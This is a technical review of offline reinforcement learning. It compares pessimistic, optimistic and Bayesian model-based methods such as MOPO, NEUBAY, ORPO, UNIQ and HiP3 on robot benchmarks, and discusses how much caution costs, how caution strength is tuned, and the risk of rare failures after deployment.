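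### How much of the benefit comes from avoiding model errors?

Sims and colleagues infer that the older penalties work mainly by accident. A model is usually most uncertain far from the data, and edge-of-reach states tend to be there too, so a penalty for uncertainty also keeps the agent away from them. As evidence, they compared MOPO's penalty with the variance among RAVL's critics. The correlations on single datasets were 0.49 for Hopper, 0.43 for Walker2d and 0.27 for HalfCheetah.

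These correlations are modest. Even at the highest, one quantity explains only about a quarter of the variation in the other. They are consistent with the accidental explanation but don't show how much of the benefit it accounts for. The perfect-model test doesn't settle this either, because it shows that agents can fail without model errors but not that model errors are harmless when they exist.

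Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the models for the main benchmarks are already very accurate, and that in other settings both problems may occur together. In their tests on robots controlled from camera images, RAVL did better with a penalty on model uncertainty than without one.

Later work supports part of their account. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* compares several uncertainty thresholds for stopping rollouts, without any penalty. With the strictest threshold, which kept only the most reliable steps, scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets, and Q-values rose far above the returns the agents earned. If model errors were the main danger, this threshold should have been the safest. Letting rollouts run longer prevented both problems. But a penalty still helped on Hopper's medium dataset, where adding one to the long rollouts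 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a trade-off between value errors and model errors. Short rollouts require many value updates that rely on other value estimates, so errors in the values accumulate, while in long rollouts the model's errors accumulate.

Other researchers still consider model error the main problem. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that each step of a rollout can look plausible while the whole sequence drifts into something unlike any recorded sequence. It reports that the similarity between a simulated sequence and the recorded ones predicts failed rollouts much better than the uncertainty of individual steps. If so, the per-step uncertainty that MOPO uses is the wrong quantity to penalize, even where model errors are the problem.

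The clearest case of model exploitation is in experiments with the ANYmal-D robot. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained policies with a MOPO-style penalty at several values of lambda. With a lambda of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed badly under the real dynamics, as MOPO's designers would have predicted. With a lambda of 1, the simulated reward rose steadily and uncertainty stayed under control. The failures on D4RL had another cause, since the rewards in the model had matched the true ones there.

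### Learning from wrong rewards

A cautious agent can also do well because the data it stays close to contain mostly good behaviour. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed how strong this effect can be by training agents on wrong rewards. They kept the recorded states and actions but replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward.

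The experiments used about 16,000 agents, trained on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The five algorithms were CQL, IQL, two provably pessimistic actor-critic methods (ATAC and PSPI), and Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past steps and a desired return. On Hopper, ATAC agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the behaviour policy and than a policy trained to imitate it. In some cases they beat agents trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

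Pessimism itself rewards staying within the data. Suppose every recorded reward is 0, and the agent values anything outside the data at the worst possible return, −1 per step forever, which totals −100 with a discount factor of 0.99. A policy that keeps the robot hopping within recorded states is worth 0. If the recordings stop when the robot falls, a policy that falls after five steps leaves the data and is worth 0.99⁵ × −100, or about −95. The agent therefore learns not to fall without ever receiving a reward or a punishment. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

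The effect depends partly on how the data was prepared. The tests with wrong rewards used Hopper and Walker2d datasets without the transitions that end an episode. If those transitions had been left in, the agent would have learned that a fall is followed by a value of 0, so with negated rewards it could have stopped losing reward by falling.

Staying within the data is also not enough if an agent can do so while behaving badly. An agent trained on negated rewards prefers the recorded behaviour that earns the least true reward. If the recordings included a robot that stood still without falling, the agent would learn to stand still. Li and colleagues therefore prove their result under two conditions. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and every policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong rewards must be close to the best policy for the true rewards. They call data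 that meet the second condition positively biased.

Their experiments show how much depends on the data:

- **Hopper and Walker2d.** Recordings of these robots end when they fall, so in most of the datasets the longer recordings have higher returns. ATAC and PSPI generally learned good policies there from wrong rewards. CQL almost always failed on the Walker2d data that did not come from experts.
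- **Medium-replay data for the same robots.** These come from many different policies, so there are more ways to stay upright, some of them poor. Agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true ones.
- **HalfCheetah.** Every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length gives no clue to quality. In most cases, agents trained on wrong rewards did no better than imitation.
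- **Expert data.** All five algorithms reached expert level on Walker2d and HalfCheetah with wrong rewards, because staying within the data meant acting like the expert.

Adding varied data can make an agent more dependent on correct rewards, although it also improves the best policy the agent could learn.

The result makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. A high score on Hopper may come from good data and a tendency to stay close to them, with little contribution from the rewards. Li and colleagues suggest also training each algorithm on wrong rewards, to isolate the effect of the rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a similar control, training IQL on each dataset once with the true rewards and once with every reward set to zero. On most of its tasks, these two scores were the upper and lower limits for agents trained on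 learned rewards, so the rewards mattered there. The paper notes that on data from experts alone, offline algorithms largely ignore the rewards and imitate the experts.

Li and colleagues' experiments included no method that uses a learned dynamics model. Their proofs cover MOPO and MOReL, but they do not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, and a neural network may fail to learn such a policy.

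The survival instinct could be useful for safety. Li and colleagues removed the steps marked unsafe from a benchmark's data and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The agents performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods, which were given all the data and told how much unsafe behavior was acceptable. The agents also usually took few unsafe steps, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

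The same tendency preserves bad habits in the data. If doctors consistently undertreated one group of patients, the records for that group would lack the better treatment. A pessimistic agent would then keep undertreating them, and changing the rewards would not easily correct this.

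## How much performance does caution cost?

A cautious agent gives up whatever it could have gained by acting outside its data. How much it loses depends mainly on the quality of the data and on whether the agent can do the task by acting roughly as the recorded agents did.

MOPO's benchmark results show both effects. The table averages the D4RL scores that Yu and colleagues reported in 2020 for the three moving robots. Behaviour cloning imitates the data and ignores the rewards. BRAC-v is BRAC with a value penalty. MOPO builds on MBPO, which has no penalty.

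| Dataset type | Behaviour cloning | BRAC-v | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| medium | 23.9 | 53.0 | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| medium-replay | 20.5 | 15.9 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| medium-expert | 51.4 | 37.6 | 24.4 | 43.9 |

MOPO did best on the random and medium-replay data, which contain varied behaviour but little worth copying. On the medium data, which come from a single policy, BRAC-v was well ahead. Yu and colleagues suspect that these data contain too few different actions for the model to generalize.

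On the medium-expert data, cloning beat all three. Most of its lead came from Hopper, where it scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. MOPO did better than cloning on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Hopper's medium-expert dataset was the only one of the twelve where MOPO scored below MBPO, which reached 56.0 with a standard deviation of 34.5. The penalty therefore rarely lowered the score compared with using the same kind of model without it.

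The loss on Hopper has since disappeared. Several cautious methods now score about 113 on that dataset, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Imitation has also improved. Ding reports that imitation alone scores about as well on D4RL as many popular offline methods if the policy can represent several good actions in the same state, as a diffusion policy can.

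### When copying is enough

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared copying with a pessimistic agent that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely recorded actions. They assume that the total return of any episode lies between 0 and 1, as in a task where the agent either succeeds once or fails. S is the number of states, N the number of records, and H the effective horizon, 1/(1 − gamma). C is again the measure of how well the data cover a policy, here the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two methods lose at most:

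- copying: (C − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N
- pessimistic agent: √(C × S × H/N) + C × S × H/N

Suppose there are 1,000 states, a horizon of 100 and 100 million records. If C is 1, the bound is 0.001 for copying and about 0.03 for the pessimistic agent. If C is 1.01, so that the best policy takes some action 1% more often than it appears in the data, the bound for copying rises to about 0.5, while the bound for the pessimistic agent hardly changes. More data can't reduce the first term in the bound for copying, because the copy reproduces the expert's departures from the best policy.

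When the data come from a perfect expert, no method can beat copying the expert in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues prove that every algorithm must lose about S × H/N on some problem. The loss comes from states that the expert never visited, where neither the copy nor the pessimistic agent has any data.

C can exceed 1 even when the expert acts perfectly, for example when the agent starts from different places than the expert did. The pessimistic agent can then use the rewards to work out what to do in states the expert rarely visited.

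Rewards also help when only a few states are critical, meaning they require exactly the right action. A robot crossing an open room can take many routes to a doorway, but has to steer precisely through it. An agent can learn from the rewards that most directions in the room are acceptable, while a copying agent tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices everywhere. On a path along a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal, every state is critical and this advantage disappears.

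Experiments on robot and maze tasks with expert data support only part of this argument. CQL with its usual settings did worse than copying on 9 of 11 tasks. After Kumar and colleagues used only the offline data to adjust its networks, it did better than copying on 8 of 11, though often by a small margin. On a large maze, copying succeeded in 4.8% of attempts and the adjusted CQL in none. On a task where a robot arm closes one drawer, opens another and grasps an object, copying succeeded in 17.4% of attempts and the adjusted CQL in 49.7%.

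CQL did better with imperfect data than copying did with expert data. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on recordings of a noisy expert, including failed attempts, and trained the copying agent on an equal amount of clean expert data. On three robot-arm tasks, CQL succeeded on 85.7% to 92.4% of attempts, compared with 14.5% to 33.2% for copying.

Unlike a perfect expert's recordings, a noisy expert's show what happens after a mistake and how to recover from it. In theory, when such data cover the best policy's path, the bound on a pessimistic agent's loss grows with the square root of the task's length. The bound for an agent that copies its data grows in proportion to the length, even when the data come from an expert. Making a task 100 times as long would therefore multiply the first bound by about 10 and the second by 100.

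### When the task leads away from the data

Caution reduces performance most when good behaviour is missing from the data. Yu and colleagues measured this loss for policy constraints on two tasks with changed rewards, in which a HalfCheetah had to jump and an ant had to run at an angle.

| | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded episode | −1,023 | 867 |
| Best recorded episode | 1,809 | 2,312 |
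| BEAR | 17 | 1,658 |
| BRAC, penalty in the policy update only | 1,070 | 1,807 |
| BRAC-v | 871 | 2,333 |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 |

On the jumping task, the best constrained policy earned about a quarter of MOPO's return and less than the best recorded episode. On the ant task, BRAC-v came within 198 points of MOPO's return, and each method's standard deviation across seeds was just under 140. BRAC-v also slightly exceeded the best recorded episode, although Yu and colleagues write that model-free methods couldn't do this.

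The difference probably comes from how much the new task differs from the old one. If the ant's reward is its speed in the target direction, an ant that runs straight ahead when the target is 30° to the side still earns about 87% (cos 30°) of what it would earn by running the right way at the same speed. A policy that copies past behaviour therefore does well on the ant task, whereas a HalfCheetah that copies its recorded running doesn't learn to jump.

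### Exploring the model optimistically

A reward penalty lowers the value of uncertain actions. The policy trained on the penalized rewards also generates the model rollouts, so it tries those actions less often in the model. The agent may then never find out that some of them lead to high rewards even after the penalty.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, separate these two effects by training two policies. Their method, ORPO, repeats the following steps:

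1. Train a rollout policy in the learned model on the predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and store its rollouts.
2. Replace the rewards in those rollouts with MOPO's penalized rewards.
3. Train a second policy on these rollouts, the recorded data and its own rollouts, all with cautious rewards. Only this policy acts in the real environment.

In a toy problem, the agent starts in a band across the middle of a square and has to reach a high-reward corner, but the data cover only that band. MOPO's policy never reached the corner because the penalty there was too high. ORPO's policy reached it and avoided the low-reward areas.

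Zhai and colleagues compared ORPO with MOPO on 12 D4RL datasets. ORPO averaged 67.5 and MOPO 50.8, and ORPO scored higher on 11 of the 12. On the jumping task, ORPO earned a return of 5,218 and MOPO 4,412. They then made the task harder by using data from a random policy and adding a penalty for unhealthy postures. On this version, ORPO earned 4,868, COMBO 2,783 and MOPO −1,882.

On Walker2d's medium-replay dataset, ORPO's main benefit seems to come from weakening the uncertainty penalty during rollouts, not from seeking uncertainty. It scored 91.8 with a small bonus for uncertainty and 91.3 with an equally small penalty. Large bonuses lowered the score sharply, to 8.6 at a bonus weight of 1.

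Hopper remained difficult. ORPO scored 30.4 on the medium dataset, where several other methods scored above 90, and 9.2 on the random dataset, where MOPO scored 31.7. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Hopper's episodes often end when the robot takes unfamiliar actions, which makes most of the optimistic rollouts useless.

### Training for the average model

ORPO still penalizes uncertainty when it trains the final policy. NEUBAY, the algorithm in "Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism", uses no uncertainty penalty. It takes the Bayesian approach of training an agent with memory to maximize its average return over many plausible models.

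In the earlier two-armed bandit example, the data contain only one of the two actions, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Suppose the ensemble's models predict an average reward of 0.6 for the other action, and disagree by 0.3 about it and by 0.03 about the known one. If lambda is above 0.1/0.27, or about 0.37, the penalized agent always takes the known action.

An agent with a memory can experiment. Suppose it has 100 turns, tries the unknown action ten times, and keeps it only if it pays at least six times. This simple rule isn't the best possible, but it shows what the agent stands to gain and lose:

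| Chance that the unknown action pays | Penalized agent's average total | Experimenting agent's average total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 46.8 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 79.1 |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 50 | 60.2 |

The potential gain is smaller when the data already contain a very good action.

NEUBAY extends this idea to robots as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of 100 dynamics models on the data.
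2. Start each rollout from a recorded state, together with everything that happened before it in that episode. Pick one model at random and keep it for the whole rollout, whereas MOPO picks a new one at each step.
3. Let a policy with a memory choose each action, based on all the states, actions and rewards so far. Since each model behaves a little differently, the policy can learn to recognize which one it is in.
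4. Stop the rollout where the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. MOReL gives a large penalty at such a point, but NEUBAY gives none.

Without a penalty, an agent needs another way to keep Q-values from growing too large, and NEUBAY uses long rollouts. In a rollout of h steps, the Q-value at the end is weighted by gamma^h, and the rest of the estimate comes from simulated rewards. If the final Q-value is 100 too high and gamma is 0.99, the estimate at the start is about 95 too high after five steps, 53 after 64 steps, and 0.6 after 512. Long rollouts also limit the damage from states reached only at the end of a rollout, which Sims and colleagues identified as a cause of exploding Q-values.

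Long rollouts help only if the model stays accurate enough. NEUBAY's models use layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predicted states on one HalfCheetah dataset diverged after around ten steps. When the models used layer normalization and rollouts stopped only at the threshold, a quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps on most tasks with 1,000-step episodes.

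### Where pessimism still wins

NEUBAY was tested on 33 datasets. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, and in Adroit, a robot hand manipulates objects. NeoRL is a newer benchmark with the same three moving robots as D4RL, but its data come from more predictable policies and so cover fewer actions. The last column gives the best average among the cautious baselines, though for Adroit and AntMaze the comparison includes only methods with a learned model.

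| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL moving robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL moving robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had a lower average on every benchmark, but it set a new best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. Its results varied with the data roughly as expected from the bandit. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

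To isolate the effect of pessimism, NEUBAY's designers also tested it with an uncertainty penalty. They divided each uncertainty estimate by its average in the dataset so that a given lambda would have roughly the same effect in different tasks.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Lambda 0.04 | Lambda 0.2 | Lambda 1 | Lambda 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL moving robots | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
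| NeoRL moving robots | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, three datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, four datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A weak penalty made almost no difference on D4RL, while a strong one lowered the score by more than 20 points. This comparison slightly favours the version without a penalty, because the researchers had already chosen the other settings for that version.

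The averages also obscure large gains from a penalty on some datasets. The right penalty nearly doubled the score on Hopper's medium dataset. It also raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper's random dataset, above any earlier method in the comparison, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on recordings of people turning a pen with the robot hand. Each of these datasets needed a different lambda, so the designer can't get all three gains with one setting, and a wrong guess could lower the score by as much as the right one would raise it.

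Memory contributed less than the theory might suggest, except on AntMaze. Replacing NEUBAY's policy with one that sees only the current state, and retuning the share of real data for it, lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's moving robots and raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Most of NEUBAY's performance on the moving robots therefore seems to come from its long rollouts, not from adapting to the real environment. On the four AntMaze datasets, however, the same change lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

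### Benchmarks newer than D4RL

The largest recent comparison gives reason to doubt that any one kind of caution is best. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets from Minari, the maintained successor to D4RL. For most pairings of an algorithm with a continuous-action dataset, they trained about 200 policies with different settings.

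The strongest methods had similar average scores, and different ones led in different environments. On 49 datasets, IQL scored below BCQ with the settings from the original papers but above it after tuning. Tuning also made behaviour cloning, which often appears near the bottom of published rankings, much more competitive. Part of the apparent advantage of cautious methods over behaviour cloning may therefore come from tuning only the cautious methods.

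The study covers CQL, IQL and several policy constraints, but no method with a learned dynamics model, so we can't tell from it how much a penalty like MOPO's would reduce performance on these datasets. Its scores also use a different scale, because Omi and colleagues define the expert as whichever policy generated the dataset. On a dataset of poor behaviour, an agent can match that "expert" and still perform badly.

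Other new benchmarks test abilities that the D4RL robot tasks hardly require. Omi and colleagues describe OGBench, which has 85 datasets and tests whether an agent can combine parts of different recordings, plan over long periods and cope with randomness. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) uses NeoRL2, whose tasks include delayed effects and safety constraints. Both are common in real applications, where average return is often not all that matters.

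### Average return and rare failures

Most of these comparisons rank methods by average return, which can hide rare disasters, as can a guarantee on expected return. Suppose a cautious policy earns 80 in every episode, while a bold one earns 100 unless it fails, in which case it earns 0. The bold policy has the higher average if it fails in fewer than one episode in five. If a failure also destroys a robot worth 10,000 points, the bold policy is better only if it fails in fewer than about one episode in 500.

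Benchmark tests have too few episodes to detect failures this rare. NEUBAY's D4RL scores come from six separately trained policies, with 20 test episodes each. If every policy failed once in 200 episodes, which is far too often for the expensive robot, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no failures in the 120 episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 500 episodes takes about 1,500 episodes without a failure. The designer of an offline agent usually can't run that many in the real environment.

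Another risk is that performance varies between training runs. On Walker2d's medium dataset, NEUBAY averaged 106.4, the best score in its comparison, but the standard deviation across its six policies was 23.0. CBOP, a method that penalizes uncertain value estimates, averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If NEUBAY's scores follow a normal distribution, about one training run in three would do worse than CBOP's average, and one in eight would score below 80. A designer who can't test several policies and discard the bad ones might reasonably prefer CBOP.

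An agent that experiments after deployment adds a risk that doesn't show up in the average or the spread. In the bandit, a bad experiment loses at most one point per turn. If the unknown action instead gave a high reward but caused an accident once in 1,000 tries, the agent would see no accident in its ten trials 99% of the time. It would then keep taking the action, with about a 10% chance of an accident over 100 turns.

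Zhai and colleagues write that ORPO may do worse than ordinary penalized methods in tasks that strictly prohibit unfamiliar actions. The NEUBAY paper recommends its method for settings that permit adaptation after deployment, and suggests restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

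## How is the strength of the caution set before the agent is used?

Each family of cautious methods has a setting that determines how cautious the agent is, such as lambda in MOPO, alpha in CQL, tau in IQL or the threshold in MOReL. A poor value can ruin the result, as NEUBAY's tests with different lambdas showed.

Researchers usually train policies with many strengths of caution, run each policy in a simulator and report the best. A hospital or factory that chose offline learning because experiments are dangerous can't safely test policies this way. Its dataset doesn't show which strength is best either, because it only records how past policies performed.

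### How much published scores depend on trials

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, calculated how well a designer could expect to do by trying only some of a method's settings. Suppose a method has three possible settings, with returns of 20, 50 and 80. A designer who tries one at random gets 50 on average. One who tries two at random and keeps the better gets 70 on average. One who tries all three gets 80, which is the figure a paper would normally report.

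They applied this to published results from the NeoRL benchmark. The table shows the expected return on Hopper of the best policy found.

| Method | Settings in the search | 1 policy tried | 3 tried | 8 tried | All tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,742 | 1,986 | 2,062 |
| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 24 | 46 | 78 |

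CQL beats cloning by 30% if designers can try every setting, but cloning does better if they can try only four policies or fewer. CQL also had 30 chances to find a good setting, while cloning had three. MOPO failed on this dataset with every setting in its search.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's calculation treats each trial as showing a policy's true average return. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, count single episodes instead, because each one may be expensive and its result is partly luck. Their test works as follows:

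1. Fix a range for each setting in advance and use the same range for every dataset. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from these ranges, run each for many episodes, and store the scores.
2. Draw eight of the 20 policies. A bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing trials among options with uncertain payoffs, repeatedly picks one of the eight and sees its score from a single episode.
3. After each trial, record the true average return of the policy that looks best at that point.
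4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 500 times and average the results.

Jackson and colleagues ran ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC, which builds on TD3+BC, ranked first for at least one number of trials on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. On the six datasets with mazes, a kitchen or a robot hand, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth or beat behaviour cloning at any number of trials. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to settings that fit the three moving robots on which the methods' designers had tested them. Instead of running trials, people often borrow settings from a similar task that has a simulator. These results suggest that this works only when the tasks are very similar.

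Many model-based methods also get help from the real environment by using a hand-written rule, copied from the simulator, for when an episode ends, such as when the robot has fallen. Jackson and colleagues kept this rule to make their results comparable with earlier ones, but they call it an unrealistic assumption.

More trials can make the choice worse at first. Jackson and colleagues found that some ReBRAC policies on Hopper's medium dataset, which they call distractor policies, had a lower average return than others but a higher best episode. Suppose four of eight policies always earn 80, and the other four earn 100 or 20 with equal chance, so they average 60. A designer who has tried only one policy, chosen at random, has to pick it, and the expected true return is 70. If the designer instead tries each policy once and picks the highest score, there is a 94% chance of picking one of the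 erratic policies, and the expected true return falls to about 61. Ten episodes per policy would reduce the chance of a wrong choice to about 20%, but that takes 80 episodes in the real environment.

### Estimating a policy's return from records

A designer who can't run trials can try to estimate each policy's return from the dataset. MOPO's penalized return can't be used to choose lambda, because raising lambda can only lower a policy's penalized return. A designer who picked the lambda with the highest penalized return would always pick 0. In theory, the penalized return is a lower bound on the real return, but only if lambda is large enough, and the designer can't tell from the data how large that is.

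Importance sampling estimates a policy's return without a model. It weights each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy was than the old one to take the recorded actions. The weight is a product with one factor per step:

weight = [π(a₁) / β(a₁)] × [π(a₂) / β(a₂)] × … × [π(a_H) / β(a_H)]

The estimate is correct on average if the designer knows the behaviour policy's probabilities, β, and β gives some probability to every action the new policy takes. But it may depend on only a few of the records. For example, a hospital might have 10,000 patient records and a new policy that always chooses the treatment doctors choose 80% of the time. With 18 decisions per patient, the doctors' choices would match the policy's throughout in about 1.8% of records, or 180 patients. With 72 hourly decisions, the expected number of matching records is 0.001, so there would almost certainly be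 no records to base the estimate on.

Smaller changes to the policy only delay the problem. If doctors choose each of two treatments half the time and the new policy chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, each decision multiplies the average squared weight by 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. With 100 decisions per record, a thousand records are worth about as much as 20 records of the new policy, and with 200 decisions they are worth less than one.

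Fitted Q evaluation avoids this product. It trains a Q-network for one fixed policy on the recorded transitions, then averages the Q-values over starting states. Because it doesn't search for the highest-valued action, it avoids one source of overestimation. But the training targets still contain the network's own estimates, so bootstrapping can multiply a constant error by up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, and by up to 1,000 with 0.999. The targets also depend on Q-values for the policy's actions, which are least reliable when the policy leaves the data. The estimate is therefore worst for the least cautious policies, for which the designer most needs an accurate one. Wang, Foster and Kakade's lower bound implies that evaluating even a single fixed policy can take billions of records in the worst case.

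Choosing the policy with the highest estimated return adds another error, because that estimate is often too high, as with the ten untried actions.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared several ways of choosing policies from the data alone. The best method depended on how many of the chosen policies the designer could then try. When that number was small, picking policies at random was sometimes competitive.

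### Rules that fit the penalty to the data

A rule can at least keep the setting from depending on the units of measurement. TD3+BC and NEUBAY's penalty tests do this by rescaling, but the best lambda for NEUBAY still differed between datasets.

Lu and colleagues searched for the best configurations of a MOPO-style method and found that long rollouts with large penalties usually worked better than the short rollouts most researchers used. A lambda tuned for five-step rollouts may therefore be wrong for longer ones.

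No rule that uses only the dataset can determine how strong the caution should be. As the example with three actions showed, the best lambda can differ for the same data and predictions, depending on an action's true value. The designer needs information from outside the data, such as how bad the worst outcome could be.

### What conformal calibration promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses held-back data to put a limit on a model's errors, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. *UNIQ*, the 2026 method that varies IQL's caution by state, uses it as follows:

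1. Hold back 20% of the recorded transitions from training.
2. For each held-back transition, calculate |r + gamma × V(s′) − V(s)|, the gap between the value predicted for a state and the value implied by the recorded reward and the next state.
3. Find the number q that 90% of these gaps don't exceed. Recalculate it every 5,000 updates as the value networks improve.
4. Divide the value networks' disagreement about a state by q. The higher the result, the more cautious the agent is about that state.

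A new transition from the same source as the held-back ones has at least a 90% chance of a gap no larger than q. This coverage guarantee holds even if the value networks are poor, because q is then larger. With 10,000 held-back transitions, the chance is also at most 90.01% if no two gaps are equal.

But the 90% is an average over the whole dataset. Suppose 5% of the transitions come from a region where the gap always exceeds q, and the gap exceeds q in about 5.3% of the others. The overall rate is then 10%. If a new policy spends half its time in the bad region, the gap will exceed q about 53% of the time. The guarantee still holds, but it applies only to transitions drawn like the recorded ones, and a new policy is meant to act differently.

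Statisticians can correct for such a shift by giving more weight to held-back examples of situations that the new policy meets more often. They need to know how much more often the policy meets those situations, and the correction can't help with situations missing from the data. UNIQ doesn't use such weights.

The gap also measures only whether the values are consistent with each other, and consistent values can still be wrong. If every value is 10 too high and gamma is 0.99, the error changes the gap by at most 0.1, because it appears in both V(s) and V(s′) and almost cancels. The guarantee covers the gaps, but UNIQ compares q with the networks' disagreement. The paper's argument that disagreement rarely exceeds q for familiar states relies on disagreement and the gaps tending to rise together, which is an empirical pattern and not a theorem. The paper describes the division by q as a global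 rescaling, not as a guarantee for each state.

UNIQ still needs tuning because it also subtracts a multiple of the networks' disagreement from the values, and the best multiple differs between datasets, even for the same robot. Each D4RL score in the table comes from a single training run.

| Multiple | Hopper, medium | Hopper, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
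| 0.5 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

The final version uses a multiple of 0 on two datasets and 0.5 on the other seven. According to the paper, held-back data were enough to make this choice. But the returns in held-back data come from the policies that generated the data, so they are little help in finding the multiple that would give the best new policy.

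The evidence that calibration itself helps is weak. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, UNIQ scored 59.3 with a multiple of 0, and a version that didn't divide by q scored 16.1 with a multiple of 1. When UNIQ also used a multiple of 1, it scored only 13.7. In the main results, UNIQ averaged 101.6 on this dataset over three runs. If the run that scored 59.3 were one of them, the other two would have to average about 123, well above any Hopper score in the paper's comparison, so this experiment probably differed from the main one in some other way.

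### Keeping several policies and choosing in use

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes HiP3, a method that postpones the choice until the agent is in use. It is meant for agents that can keep learning after deployment:

1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the dataset, as MOPO does.
2. Treat high predicted reward and low uncertainty as two separate goals. Train policies for five balances between them, from mostly reward to mostly caution, and for slight variations on each. Keep up to 100 policies.
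3. Run each policy once in the real environment, for at most 500 steps, and keep the best five.
4. At every step, let a bandit algorithm choose one of the five according to the current state. Continue training whichever policy acted, for 100,000 steps in total.

Training one policy for each of several lambdas is simpler, but it can miss useful compromises. Suppose three policies have reward and caution scores of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). With a weight of w on reward and 1 − w on caution, their totals are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. One of the two extreme policies always gets at least 0.5, so the middle one never has the highest total. On four datasets, a version of HiP3 that trained five policies with fixed weights averaged 62.6, compared with 82.1 for the full method.

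HiP3's designers also tested whether one level of caution could suit every situation. For each of four datasets, they took the most optimistic and the most pessimistic of the trained policies and trained each for 100,000 more steps, once on the same task as in the data and once on an altered version. In the altered version, gravity was 11.5 instead of 9.8, friction was 20% higher, the simulator added noise, and the reward gave less weight to speed and more to saving effort.

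| Dataset | Same task, optimistic | Same task, pessimistic | Changed task, optimistic | Changed task, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The pessimistic policy did better on all four datasets when the task stayed the same. The optimistic policy did better on all four when the task changed, though by only 1.5 points on one of them. A likely reason is that a pessimistic policy stays where the old data were reliable, which helps only while those data still describe the environment. An optimistic policy explores more and so collects more informative new data. The best lambda therefore depends on whether the environment will change, which the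 dataset can't show.

These scores were measured after 100,000 steps of further learning, so they don't show that an optimistic policy is better to deploy in a changed environment if it can't learn there, or that it is safe in its first hours.

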